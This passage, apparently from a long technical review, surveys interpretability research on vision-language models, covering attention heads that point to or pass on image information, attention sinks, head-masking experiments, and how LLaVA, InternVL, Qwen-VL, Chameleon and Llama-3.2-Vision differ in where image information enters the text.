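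The evidence from photographs is mostly about locations rather than groups of heads. In staged photographs that they had joined to show three objects, Cui and colleagues found the change from location to answer at the final token. In ordinary COCO photographs, they couldn't change one factor at a time, so they strengthened the location signal in all image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-2B, this corrected 54.5 per cent of the wrong answers about spatial relations, compared with 13.1 per cent for random directions. These figures are upper bounds, because they used the best strength for each question. When they chose the strength in advance, using other questions, the location signal corrected 10 of 31 wrong answers about left and right, and random directions corrected 5. In Gemma-3-4B, the counts were 9 and 7 out of 41.

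## Where a head looks and what it passes on

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* describes several heads by the object they attend to, such as the next one in reading order. Many studies label heads this way because attention weights are easy to record and draw as a heat map over the image. But in the attention formula, the weights $a_{ij}$ determine only where a head looks, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it passes on from there.

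### The same heat map with different outputs

Suppose an image has two patches, one showing an animal and the other bare floor, and the stream at each patch has three numbers. The first is 3 for an animal and 0 for floor. The second is 1 for a dog, −1 for a cat and 0 for floor. The third is −1 on the left of the image and 1 on the right.

Two invented heads, A and B, have the same queries and keys. Their query at the final token is 1, and they take the key from the first number, so the animal patch gets a score of 3. The floor patch and the final token itself get 0. After the softmax, the animal patch has a weight of $e^3/(e^3+2) = 0.91$, and the other two have 0.045 each. The heads differ only in their values. Head A takes the value from the third number and head B from the second, and the final token's own value is zero for both:

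| Image | Weight on the animal | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on the left | 0.91 | −0.86 | 0.91 |
| Cat on the left | 0.91 | −0.86 | −0.91 |
| Dog on the right | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

On a photograph of a dog, the heat maps for attention heads A and B show the same bright spot on the dog. Only B's output distinguishes the dog from a cat, because A's value projection keeps the animal's position but discards its identity. Patching A's output from an image of a cat in the same position into the run on the dog image would change nothing.

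Real heads also discard most of what they attend to. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $W_V$ turns the 4,096 numbers of the stream into 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions in the stream have no effect on the value. If the difference between a dog and a cat lies only in those directions, the head can't pass it on, no matter how strongly it attends to the animal.

### Visual attention sinks

A head can also attend strongly to a token and pass on almost nothing. The softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is useful. But it can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *See What You Are Told* (2025) studies visual attention sinks, which are image tokens that play this role.

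If the floor patch in the example above had a score of 5 and a value of zero, it would receive 88 per cent of the attention and the animal 12 per cent, but everything the head passed on would come from the animal. Golovanevsky and colleagues found a few uninformative patches like this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which received very high weights in most heads.

Attention sinks can mislead a search for heads that take information from the image. A head that puts most of its weight on a sink among the image tokens has a high total weight on the image, and its attention is sharply focused. By either measure, it resembles a head that attends to a relevant object, such as a dog.

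### Heads named by their attention

Four groups of heads have names based on attention scores. The scores differ in which text tokens the attention comes from and which tokens it goes to:

| Heads | Attention from | Attention to | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual heads | The answer | All image tokens | More for focused attention, especially in early layers |
| Localization heads | The last text token | All image tokens | Only heads whose attention forms few clusters |
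| Visual retrieval heads | The tokens of the model's answer | The patches showing the described object | None |
| Multimodal retrieval heads | The question tokens | The passage or image that holds the answer | Minus the attention under an empty question |

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looked for visual heads in nine LLaVA variants, using questions whose answer is a single digit. A head's score is its total attention weight on the image tokens, multiplied by $1 + C f(l)$. The concentration $C$ runs from 0 for evenly spread attention to 1 for attention on a single token. The factor $f(l)$ shrinks with the layer number $l$, which favours early layers to compensate for their less concentrated attention.

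Their masking experiment avoids this bias by comparing heads within each third of the layers. In two 7B models, masking the 20 top-scoring heads in the first third lowered accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points on three benchmarks, while masking 20 random heads from the same third lowered it by 2 to 4 points. Masking the top-scoring heads lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points in the middle third and by no more than about 7 in the last third.

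The early heads seem to do more than read the image. When the top 50 were masked, accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, fell to between 10 and 16 per cent. A model that had lost only its access to the image could still get about half of these questions right by guessing, so the masked models were probably no longer giving valid answers.

A later paper, *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026), identifies visual heads in much the same way, as those that put a large share of their attention on the image and whose attention within the image has low entropy.

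Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, wanted heads whose attention maps outline an object that the text describes. They first kept only heads with enough total attention on the image (at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Then they marked every patch with an above-average weight, grouped neighbouring patches into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy:

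$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

Here $P(C_i)$ is the share of the marked patches that belong to cluster $i$. If 16 marked patches are all in one cluster, the entropy is 0, and if they split into clusters of 12 and 4, it is 0.56. Heads were ranked by how often they were among the ten with the lowest entropy for an image, across 1,000 images with descriptions.

The formula doesn't distinguish an object from a sink. If half of a head's attention goes to one patch and another tenth is spread evenly over the rest of the image, only that patch is above average, and the entropy is 0 whether the patch is part of an object or a sink. Kang and colleagues therefore separately compared the heads' attention with the objects' true outlines. Heads that ranked higher matched the outlines better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

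The combined attention maps of three heads were enough to locate the described object. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method scored 86.5 per cent on one standard test set, close to the 87.0 per cent scored by Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned to write bounding boxes. An outside method can therefore read an object's location from these heads' attention. The researchers did not remove the heads, so this result doesn't establish that the model uses them to answer.

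### Masking visual retrieval heads

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* addresses this gap by choosing the score according to the effect of masking the top-ranked heads. The model receives a description and writes a bounding box, and a head's score is its attention from the box's tokens to the patches of the described object. Measuring attention from the output tokens mattered most. Masking heads chosen by attention from the description's tokens did less harm. Masking localization heads, chosen by the method of Kang and colleagues, also did less harm than masking the same number of visual retrieval heads.

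The paper puts visual retrieval heads at 1.7 to 2.6 per cent of all heads. This range largely reflects the decision to mask 20 heads, which is 1.7 per cent of 1,152 heads and 2.6 per cent of 784. Masking so few heads is enough to disrupt the task, but this does not show that the other heads contribute nothing.

Masking those 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell to about 7 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when 20 random heads were masked. The model usually still wrote a valid box, but in the wrong place, so it had not simply stopped working. The same heads also mattered for other questions about images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

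| Benchmark | No masking | Random heads masked | Visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (VAW) | 74.8% | 74.3% | 51.0% |
| Spatial reasoning (Spatial457) | 78.2% | 76.4% | 36.9% |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 88.4% | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 66.5% | 69.4% | 43.0% |

This is good evidence that the heads do more than help write coordinates. The paper also acknowledges that attention shows where a head gets visual evidence more than what information the head takes from it.

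### Multimodal retrieval heads in long documents

Random heads can be too lenient a control. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* examines this problem for visual heads more generally. An experiment on long documents shows how much a head's layer alone can matter. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens that mixed text and pictures, with the evidence for the answer in one passage or picture.

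Each head's score was the attention from the question tokens to the evidence, minus the score the head got when the question was replaced with "N/A". The subtraction was meant to remove attention unrelated to the question, such as attention to a sink. Between 4.4 and 10.2 per cent of heads accounted for half of the remaining positive attention to the evidence.

They then masked the top 5 per cent, or 58 heads, in Qwen3-VL-8B. On the task of matching a picture hidden in the document to one of several candidates, they compared this with two random controls:

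| Masked heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 layer-matched random heads | 22.8% |
| 58 multimodal retrieval heads | 0% |

Masking layer-matched random heads causes more than half of the total drop. Masking the retrieval heads does more harm, but a score of zero is suspiciously low for a task on which guessing should sometimes succeed, so some of the masked model's answers may have been unusable. On another benchmark, masking the top 5 per cent made 6 per cent of the outputs endlessly repetitive, and masking the top 10 per cent raised that to 28 per cent.

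Li and colleagues also kept the 58 heads in place and blocked them only from carrying information from the evidence to the question and the answer. Accuracy at finding pictures again fell to zero, and accuracy at finding text fell from 100 to 20.6 per cent. This test is more informative than removing the heads because it left the heads' other functions intact, so the damage must come mainly from losing the blocked information.

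On average, the top 5 per cent of heads for pictures and the top 5 per cent for text had 51 per cent of their heads in common. Turning the text evidence into an image of the same words raised the overlap with the heads for ordinary text to 79 per cent. The content of the evidence therefore seems to matter more than whether it arrives as image tokens. Many of the heads for text predate the model's vision training, since 46 of the 58 in Qwen3-VL-8B were also among the top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B.

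### Pointing to the right image

All these scores measure where a head looks. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, also measured what each head's output contains. They built 6,000 prompts, each with five or six photographs separated by unrelated text. A typical question is "Which caption best describes the image above that contains zebra?" Only one photograph shows a zebra, but all four captions mention zebras, so the model needs that photograph to choose between them. The main experiments used the 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which have 1,152 heads each.

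The researchers examined every head at the last mention of "zebra", which comes after all the photographs. To score a head as a pointer, they added up its attention weights on each photograph and checked whether the zebra photograph had the highest total. They calculated the weights from the queries and keys before the rotation that encodes position, so the score only approximates the attention the model uses.

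The best pointer head in all four models was head 10 in layer 21. It picked the right photograph in 87 to 92 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model. Guessing would be right in 18 per cent, and the median head was right in about 20 per cent.

This head also worked on Visual Haystacks, a benchmark with questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" Its attention picked the right photograph out of ten in 79 to 84 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and 75 per cent for a specialised retrieval model based on Qwen3-VL. The comparison isn't quite even, because the head uses detailed image tokens and the prompt up to the word "sofa", while the other two models compare one summary vector per image with a short phrase.

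The models answered only 66 to 68 per cent of the same yes-or-no questions correctly. If a model always answered correctly when this head pointed to the right photograph and guessed the rest of the time, it would score about 90 per cent. Many of the errors must therefore come from later steps, such as passing on information about the chosen photograph or finding the bottle in it.

### Finding the image in a head's output

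Park and colleagues trained a small image retriever for each head to score heads as writers. Each retriever has two linear maps into a shared 256-dimensional space. One maps the head's output, a 128-dimensional vector, and the other maps the average of a photograph's image tokens as they enter the backbone. Training moves the mapped output closer to the photograph that the question refers to and away from other photographs. The language model stays frozen.

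The researchers then tested each retriever on a pool of 1,200 photographs. Retrievers using the outputs of the best writer heads found the right photograph in 47 to 60 per cent of cases, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for the median head.

Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointer heads were also among the top 100 writer heads. Two unrelated rankings would share about nine, so pointing and writing are related, but most heads on each list are missing from the other. Noise explains little of this difference, because when the researchers ranked writer heads separately on two halves of the test prompts, the lists shared 84 to 87 of their top 100.

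Among heads that pointed about equally well, some had writer scores four times as high as others. As heads A and B illustrate, heads with similar attention can produce different outputs because their value projections differ.

To test whether heads with high writer scores carry more than a general impression of the photograph, the researchers trained retrievers to find the region around the zebra instead of the whole photograph. They tested the retrievers on regions that all showed the same kind of animal or object. With the top 100 heads, the retrievers found the right region in 42 to 48 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for guessing. The outputs of these heads therefore contain details of the particular zebra as well as its category.

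Heads on the writer list alone aren't among the best pointers, so it is less obvious how they get this information. The researchers split these heads' outputs by source. The part from the zebra photograph was almost as informative as the whole output, or slightly more so, while the part from text tokens was about half as informative. These heads take the information mainly from the image directly, and they attend to the right photograph two to four times as much as layer-matched random heads do. The text tokens also hold some of the information, as one would expect if the text-mediated route carries copies.

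### Removing pointers and writers

To find out which heads the answer depends on, Park and colleagues sorted the heads into those on both lists, those on only the pointer list and those on only the writer list. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero at every position from the words that identify the photograph ("a sofa") to the end of the prompt, and tested the models on Visual Haystacks. Averaged over the four models, when at least ten heads were removed, removing heads on both lists harmed performance the most. Removing heads on only the writer list had about the same effect as removing random heads.

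The pattern was clearest in a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With two photographs it answered 76.1 per cent of the questions correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to removing as many random heads, in percentage points:

| Heads removed from | 5 heads | 10 heads | 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists | −12.3 | −18.0 | −21.3 |
| The pointer list only | −1.1 | −9.4 | −13.2 |
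| The writer list only | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.7 |

The five-head column may exaggerate the difference between the first two rows. The researchers removed the best pointers in each group first, and in the four main models the best pointers overall are on both lists. In InternVL3.5-8B, for example, the first five shared heads rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 as pointers, while the first five heads found only on the pointer list rank 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15.

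Larger groups reduce this problem. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the 30 removed heads that were only on the pointer list were slightly better pointers on average than the 30 shared heads (mean rank 29 versus 35), but removing them had about the same effect as removing random heads. In that model, attending to the right photograph evidently isn't enough to make a head necessary.

InternVL3.5-8B is an exception. When there were at least five photographs and at least 25 heads were removed, heads that were only on the pointer list mattered at least as much as the shared heads. The cut-off at 100 may be partly responsible, because a pointer head that ranks 101st as a writer counts as pointer-only, even though its output may contain almost as much information as that of the head ranked 100th.

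### Information the model may not use

One objection to the writer score is that a trained retriever, like a classifier trained on the residual stream, can recover information the model ignores. From the median head's output, the retriever identifies the right photograph about a hundred times as often as guessing would, but it seems unlikely that the model uses half of its heads to identify an object such as a zebra.

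Park and colleagues accept the objection that the writer score measures only what a retriever can recover, and they rely on ablations to show what the model uses. The ablations support the objection for heads that are only on the writer list. These heads' outputs identify the photograph well, but removing them does no more harm than removing random heads. The ablations partly answer the objection for the shared heads, because the model does need their outputs.

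The lack of an effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the writer-only heads, since many of them may be redundant. Some evidence suggests that writer heads hold overlapping information. When the retrievers of the 20 to 30 best writer heads voted on which photograph was right, they came within 4 points of the best result from pointer heads, although a single writer head usually did much worse than a single pointer head.

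The harm from removing the shared heads also may not come only from losing information about the photograph, since zeroing a head removes everything it does. Kim and colleagues' head attribution and Li and colleagues' narrower intervention are more specific. Another test would replace the shared heads' outputs with those from a prompt that asks about a different photograph. If the model then answered about that photograph, the heads' outputs would be passing on which photograph the question is about, and the model would be using that information.

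## How LLaVA-style and Qwen-based models differ

A vision-language model's family name doesn't reliably show which language model it uses. LLaVA-1.5 builds on Vicuna, but LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, one of the models studied in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile et al., 2026), builds on Qwen3. InternVL-3.5 and Qwen3-VL also build on Qwen3, while Qwen2.5-VL uses an older Qwen model. When the important heads are in different places in a LLaVA model and a Qwen model, the cause could be the language model, the other components or the training.

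### From the photograph to the image tokens

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | InternViT-300M | Transformer with window attention | SigLIP-2 |
| Image size | 336 × 336 pixels | Overview and tiles of 448 × 448 | Varies with the image | Varies with the image |
| Patches per image token | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Position in the backbone | Place in the sequence | Place in the sequence | Time, row and column | Time, row and column |
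| Where image features enter | Input | Input | Input | Input and early layers |
| Backbone | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Layers × heads per layer | 32 × 32 | 36 × 32 | 28 × 28 | 36 × 32 |

LLaVA-1.5 always produces 576 image tokens. InternVL-3.5 divides the overview and each tile into 32 × 32 patches, then merges the patches in blocks of four, leaving 256 tokens for the overview and 256 for each tile. Schaumlöffel and colleagues allowed up to six tiles plus the overview, so one photograph could take up 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens.

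In the Qwen models, the number of image tokens depends on image size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that turns each two-by-two block of patches into one token, as in Qwen2.5-VL. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses attention within local windows, so its computation grows only linearly with the number of patches.

Merging affects experiments that replace image tokens. One token spans 1/24 of the image's width in LLaVA-1.5 but 1/16 in InternVL's overview, so replacing a ring one token wide around an object removes more of the background in InternVL.

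The models also differ in which parts their developers trained. LLaVA-1.5's encoder stayed frozen in both training stages, which used 558,000 image–text pairs and 665,000 instruction examples. The Qwen3-VL developers trained the SigLIP-2 encoder further on images of varying resolution. The second training stage of InternVL2, a predecessor of InternVL-3.5, updated the encoder, connector and backbone together.

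### Rows and columns in rotary encoding

LLaVA-1.5's image encoder adds a learned vector to each patch to mark its position. Its language model uses rotary encoding, which splits each query and key into two-dimensional vectors and rotates each vector by an angle proportional to the token's position in the sequence. The attention score depends on the angles between the query's vectors and the key's.

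Adjacent patches in an image can be far apart in the sequence. In a grid of 24 columns, the patch to the right is one position away and the patch directly below is 24 positions away. Suppose a query and a key are each a single arrow of length 1, start in the same direction, and turn by 10 degrees per position. The score is then cos 10° = 0.98 for the patch on the right but cos 240° = −0.5 for the patch below. Real heads have many arrows that turn at different speeds, and from these they can learn that 24 positions mean one row down.

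Two-dimensional rotary encoding assigns some arrows to the column $x$ and others to the row $y$. Liu and colleagues give the score between patches $i$ and $j$ as

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[q_i^x (k_j^x)^* e^{i(x_i-x_j)\theta} + q_i^y (k_j^y)^* e^{i(y_i-y_j)\theta}\right]$$

The complex numbers $q^x$ and $q^y$ represent the query's horizontal and vertical arrows, $k^x$ and $k^y$ represent the key's, and $\theta$ is the angle per step. The $i$ before the brackets in each exponent is the imaginary unit. With one horizontal and one vertical arrow and $\theta = 10°$, the patches to the right and below both score cos 10° + cos 0° = 1.98, so a step in either direction now has the same effect.

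Qwen2.5-VL uses this encoding in its vision encoder. Its language model uses a related version, MRoPE, which adds a third coordinate for time in videos. Qwen3-VL spreads the three coordinates evenly across high and low rotation frequencies.

To test what the two-dimensional encoding contributes, Liu and colleagues averaged the image tokens of each of two objects in Qwen2.5-VL and subtracted one average from the other. The differences for left and right lay along one line, and those for front and behind lay along another. This pattern broke down without the two-dimensional encoding. But a backbone can recover the grid without row and column coordinates. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the connector's output clearly marks the image's four corners, which seems to be enough for the backbone to locate roughly where each row ends.

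### Image features that skip the attention heads

Qwen3-VL takes features from several depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the image tokens' streams in the backbone. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports that these additions occur in the early layers. The technique comes from an earlier model, DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the original DeepStack added features from enlarged parts of the image, which gave the backbone finer detail, whereas Qwen3-VL's additions use the same grid and number of tokens as its input. They therefore provide features from other encoder layers without increasing the resolution.

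This difference matters for experiments that change the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing an image token at the input removes everything the encoder supplies to the backbone at that position. In Qwen3-VL, the early layers would still add features from the original patch unless the experimenter replaced those too. No attention head in the backbone adds these features, so a search limited to heads cannot detect them entering.

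### How deep the important heads lie

Schaumlöffel and colleagues described LLaVA's important heads as "early-mid" and InternVL's as "mid-late". Since the backbones have different numbers of layers, the table also gives each layer number as a share of the total:

| Model | Tasks patched | Important layers | Total layers | Depth | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Classification, localization | 11–16 | 32 | 34–50% | 42% |
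| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Localization, relations | 11–16 | 40 | 28–40% | 34% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Classification, localization | 16–22 | 36 | 44–61% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Relations | 16–20 | 28 | 57–71% | 64% |

InternVL's heads are close to the middle of the network. The centre of their range is 5.5 layers later than in LLaVA-1.5-7B. If LLaVA had 36 layers and its heads stayed at the same relative depth, the difference would be 3.8 layers, about 70 per cent of the original gap.

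The difference between Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5-13B is larger when measured relative to model depth. Qwen2.5-VL's relation heads are centred near layer 18 of 28, which is 4.5 layers later than in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a 40-layer model. At LLaVA's relative depth, they would be centred near layer 9.

Relative depth may not be the right measure. The two LLaVA-1.5 models have their important heads in the same numbered layers, although one model has eight more layers than the other. Their relative depths therefore differ by 8 percentage points, not much less than the 11 points between LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL. The ranges are also approximate, because the researchers read them from maps of all heads instead of using a fixed cut-off.

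Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained classifiers to read each image token's row and column from its stream. Accuracy peaked at layer 7 in InternVL and layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. InternVL's localization heads, however, come later than LLaVA's, so InternVL is not simply a delayed version of LLaVA. Liu and colleagues used similar classifiers on different photographs and found the peak for LLaVA-1.5-7B around layer 14, so the peak can differ by two layers between studies of the same model.

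### Why the heads might lie deeper

Palacios and colleagues provide a better comparison of depth because they tested several models with one method on the same six benchmarks. They blocked the text from attending to the image in a moving window of five layers and carried the image tokens' streams past the window unchanged. They also had the models classify photographs and measured how often the nearest neighbours of the final token's stream came from photographs of the same class.

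| Model | Backbone | Most harmful window | Classes most distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna | Around layer 8 (25%) | Layer 12 (38%) |
| InternVL2-8B | InternLM | Around layer 12 (38%) | Layer 16 (50%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | Qwen3 | Around layer 16 (44%) | Layer 20 (56%) |

The model with a Qwen3 backbone again uses the image in later layers than the other models, although it is a LLaVA model by name. InternVL2 also uses the image later than LLaVA-1.5 does, but it doesn't have a Qwen backbone, so something else must also be able to change which layers are important.

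One possibility is that the image tokens need more processing before their information moves to the text. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, blocking the text from attending to the image in layers 6 to 12 had no effect, but also skipping the processing of the image tokens in those layers sharply reduced performance. The image tokens evidently exchange or transform information there that the text tokens use later. In LLaVA-1.5, this processing and the transfer to the text happen in the same layers.

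Training data may also explain the difference. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was trained on 85 million image–text pairs and 22 million instruction examples, nearly 90 times as much data as LLaVA-1.5. It also has a different encoder, and its developers trained all its parts, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these differences.

The models also differ in how well they answer. Across 20 benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 57.6, InternVL2-8B 71.6 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B 75.7, the same order as their depths. A better model may do more processing before its answer is determined. Alternatively, measurements on a weaker model may be noisier because it often fails, as LLaVA-1.5-7B does on spatial relations. Schaumlöffel and colleagues reduced this problem by using only objects that all three of their models recognised, but a model can recognise an object without being able to draw its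 bounding box, and InternVL's localization score was still twice that of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The number of image tokens could also matter. Both head studies patched image positions along with text positions, so heads in a model with more image tokens have more chances to affect the answer by moving information within the image.

Training experiments by Palacios and colleagues suggest that the backbone contributes a good deal. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B's connector and the outer layers of its backbone on images but left layers 6 to 16 as they were in Vicuna, and the model kept 93.7 per cent of the fully trained model's performance. Training only the connector and layers 6 to 16 kept 98.9 per cent.

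Some of the 93.7 per cent doesn't depend on the image, because LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 27.4 on these benchmarks without the image. Since the image accounts for about half of the normal score, the 6.3 per cent loss is roughly an eighth of what the image contributes. The text model's middle layers can therefore support most of the visual performance without any training on images. They may do so with their existing heads, or the retrained layers around them may partly compensate. Patching the heads of both versions would show which.

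### The same pointer heads in two families

Park and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the backbone. They ranked heads by how reliably each attends to the photograph that a question refers to. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both started from Qwen3-8B but have different encoders and training data. They share 86 of their top 100 heads in this ranking, including the top three.

The top pointer heads of both models lie mostly in layers 18 to 27, but that explains an overlap of only about 21 heads. The overlap evidently extends to individual heads as well as layers.

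The other pairs complicate the explanation:

| Models | Same backbone | Shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 86 |
| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B | Yes | 80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and InternVL3.5-4B | No | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 82 |
| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 75 |

On average, models with the same backbone share 83 heads and models with Qwen3 backbones of different sizes share 82, so starting from the same weights adds almost nothing to the overlap.

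Head 10 in layer 21 is the best pointer in all four models, which is surprising because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If two networks were trained from independent random initialisations, there would be no reason for head 10 to have the same function in both. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 may have a common origin, or their developers may have initialised or trained them in a way that aligned their heads. In either case, the backbone family seems to determine which heads point to a photograph.

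The result also suggests that several design differences matter little for pointing. Qwen3-VL, unlike InternVL3.5, adds image features in early layers, but the same heads become pointers in both models. The evidence is weaker for differences in position encoding, because Park and colleagues' pointer scores leave out the rotation that encodes position.

The heads that were only on the pointer list mattered in some tests of InternVL3.5-8B but not in Qwen3-VL-8B, so the overlap doesn't show that the answer depends on the same heads in both models. It also doesn't show that these models use the same heads to name an object or find its edges, because Park and colleagues' task was to choose between whole photographs.

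It also can't explain head positions in Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different backbone. All four models had already learned from images, so the comparison doesn't show that the pointers existed in text-only Qwen3, although Li and colleagues' retrieval heads for text suggest that many reading heads did. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B would be a useful further test. If its best pointer is also head 10 in layer 21, the backbone would be a convincing explanation across three encoders and three training methods.

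### Reading the image through cross-attention

In Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, text positions attend to vectors from the vision encoder through a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer. The text sequence itself contains no image tokens. The developers froze the language model's own weights during training on images, so any ordinary head that moves image information from one text position to another comes from the original text model.

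Palacios and colleagues kept only some of the cross-attention layers active and measured performance as a share of the full model's:

| Cross-attention kept in layers | Multiple choice | Open questions | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–65 | 108.5% | 96.8% | 103.5% |
| All others | 34.0% | 45.0% | 39.5% |

The middle range contains 11 of the model's 20 cross-attention layers, so the number of layers can't explain such a large difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps about half of its score on the same benchmarks without any image, so even with the 39.5 per cent, the outer cross-attention layers may contribute almost nothing on their own.

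In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the backbone processes the image tokens before the text reads them, which could delay the transfer until the middle layers. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the middle layers still matter most, even though the image vectors never pass through the backbone's ordinary layers and every cross-attention layer reads the same encoder output. The reason must therefore lie partly on the text side, perhaps because text positions can use image information only after earlier layers have interpreted the question. The range from 10 to 65 is too broad for a more precise comparison with LLaVA or Qwen.

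The experiment also does not show whether the information reaches the final token directly or through the question tokens. Distinguishing these routes would require blocking cross-attention at the question tokens and at the final token separately.

### One token as a gate

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found that in Chameleon and Emu3, by contrast, most of the image information that reaches the text passes through the end-of-image token, a marker that follows the image. These models learned from text and images from the start, without a pretrained language model, and can generate both. They represent an image as tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

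The researchers gave the models 10,000 photographs of animals with the words "This animal is a". In Chameleon-7B, the marker received 40 to 50 per cent of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt in layers 2 to 6. In Emu3, it received more than 30 per cent after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an older model with a Qwen2 backbone, it received at most about 20 per cent, and most of the attention went to tokens inside the image.

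In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last token of the image received 66 to 86 per cent of the attention, but its residual stream held almost no information about the kind of animal shown. That information was in the residual stream of the end-of-image marker, whose nearest neighbours often came from photographs of the same species. Looking only at attention would therefore have led to the wrong token. In LLaVA-OneVision, the tokens inside the image held this information, and the marker held little.

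Knockout experiments showed that the marker is also necessary. In image captioning, blocking the text from attending to this one token harmed Chameleon and Emu3 more than blocking it from attending to all the tokens inside the image. The other models did not depend on a single token in this way.

The marker works somewhat like the template tokens that carry object information in LLaVA-1.5, but it comes before the question, so it has to hold a summary that suits many questions.

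Serra and colleagues also tested Janus and VILA-U, two models that generate images but started from a pretrained language model. Neither had a gate, so the ability to generate images is not enough to produce one. VILA-U also converts images into discrete tokens, so doing that is unlikely to produce a gate by itself. This leaves two possible explanations for the gate in Chameleon and Emu3: they had no pretrained language model, and their image encoders had not learned to match images with text. With only two such models, the experiment can't separate these explanations. However, fine-tuning the models spread the transfer over many image tokens, so the gate isn't a fixed consequence of the architecture.

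### Which findings hold across families

| Finding | Models |
|---|---|
| Blocking the image in the middle layers does the most harm | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, InternVL2, Cambrian |
| Relations reach the answer mainly through the text | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL |
| The final token holds a location before a colour | Models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families |
| Head 10 in layer 21 is the best pointer | InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, all with Qwen3 backbones |
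| A single marker acts as a gate | Chameleon and Emu3 |
| The arrangement of an object's tokens matters for its box | InternVL-3.5-8B |
| Relations stay accurate without a precise box | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Naming a shape fails when the question can't read the image | LLaVA-1.5-7B |

The first three findings are the most likely to hold in another model built from an encoder, a connector and a pretrained backbone. Each of the last three rests on evidence from one model, as does each layer range for InternVL-3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. No study has patched the heads of all four main designs with the same photographs, tasks and measure, so the figures don't establish that Qwen-based models generally use the image later.

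Results from these backbones may also be hard to apply to newer ones. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B has ordinary attention in only 6 of its 24 layers. The other 18 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of giving each one a softmax weight. Attention knockout would have to be done differently in those layers.

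## What head findings can explain, steer and correct

Researchers who find a set of heads may claim that the heads explain an answer, are necessary for it, or can be used to change it. An explanation has to state what information the heads carry and how it leads to the answer. To test necessity, researchers disable the heads and check whether the answer gets worse. To test steering, they make the heads attend somewhere else and check whether the answer changes to match.

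Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and the question asks for the animal on the left. If an experimenter makes ten heads at the final token attend to the right side and the model answers "cat", those heads can steer the answer. They may not be necessary, though, because the model may still answer "dog" when they can't attend to the image, using information copied into the question tokens. Other heads may be necessary for copying that information, yet redirecting them may only garble the answer.

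### Heads that follow the description

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention follows whichever part of an image the model is describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in the first panel from the left, the second, and so on. If $A_{k,j}$ is a head's average attention from the final token to panel $j$ when the question asks about panel $k$, its gaze score is

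$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

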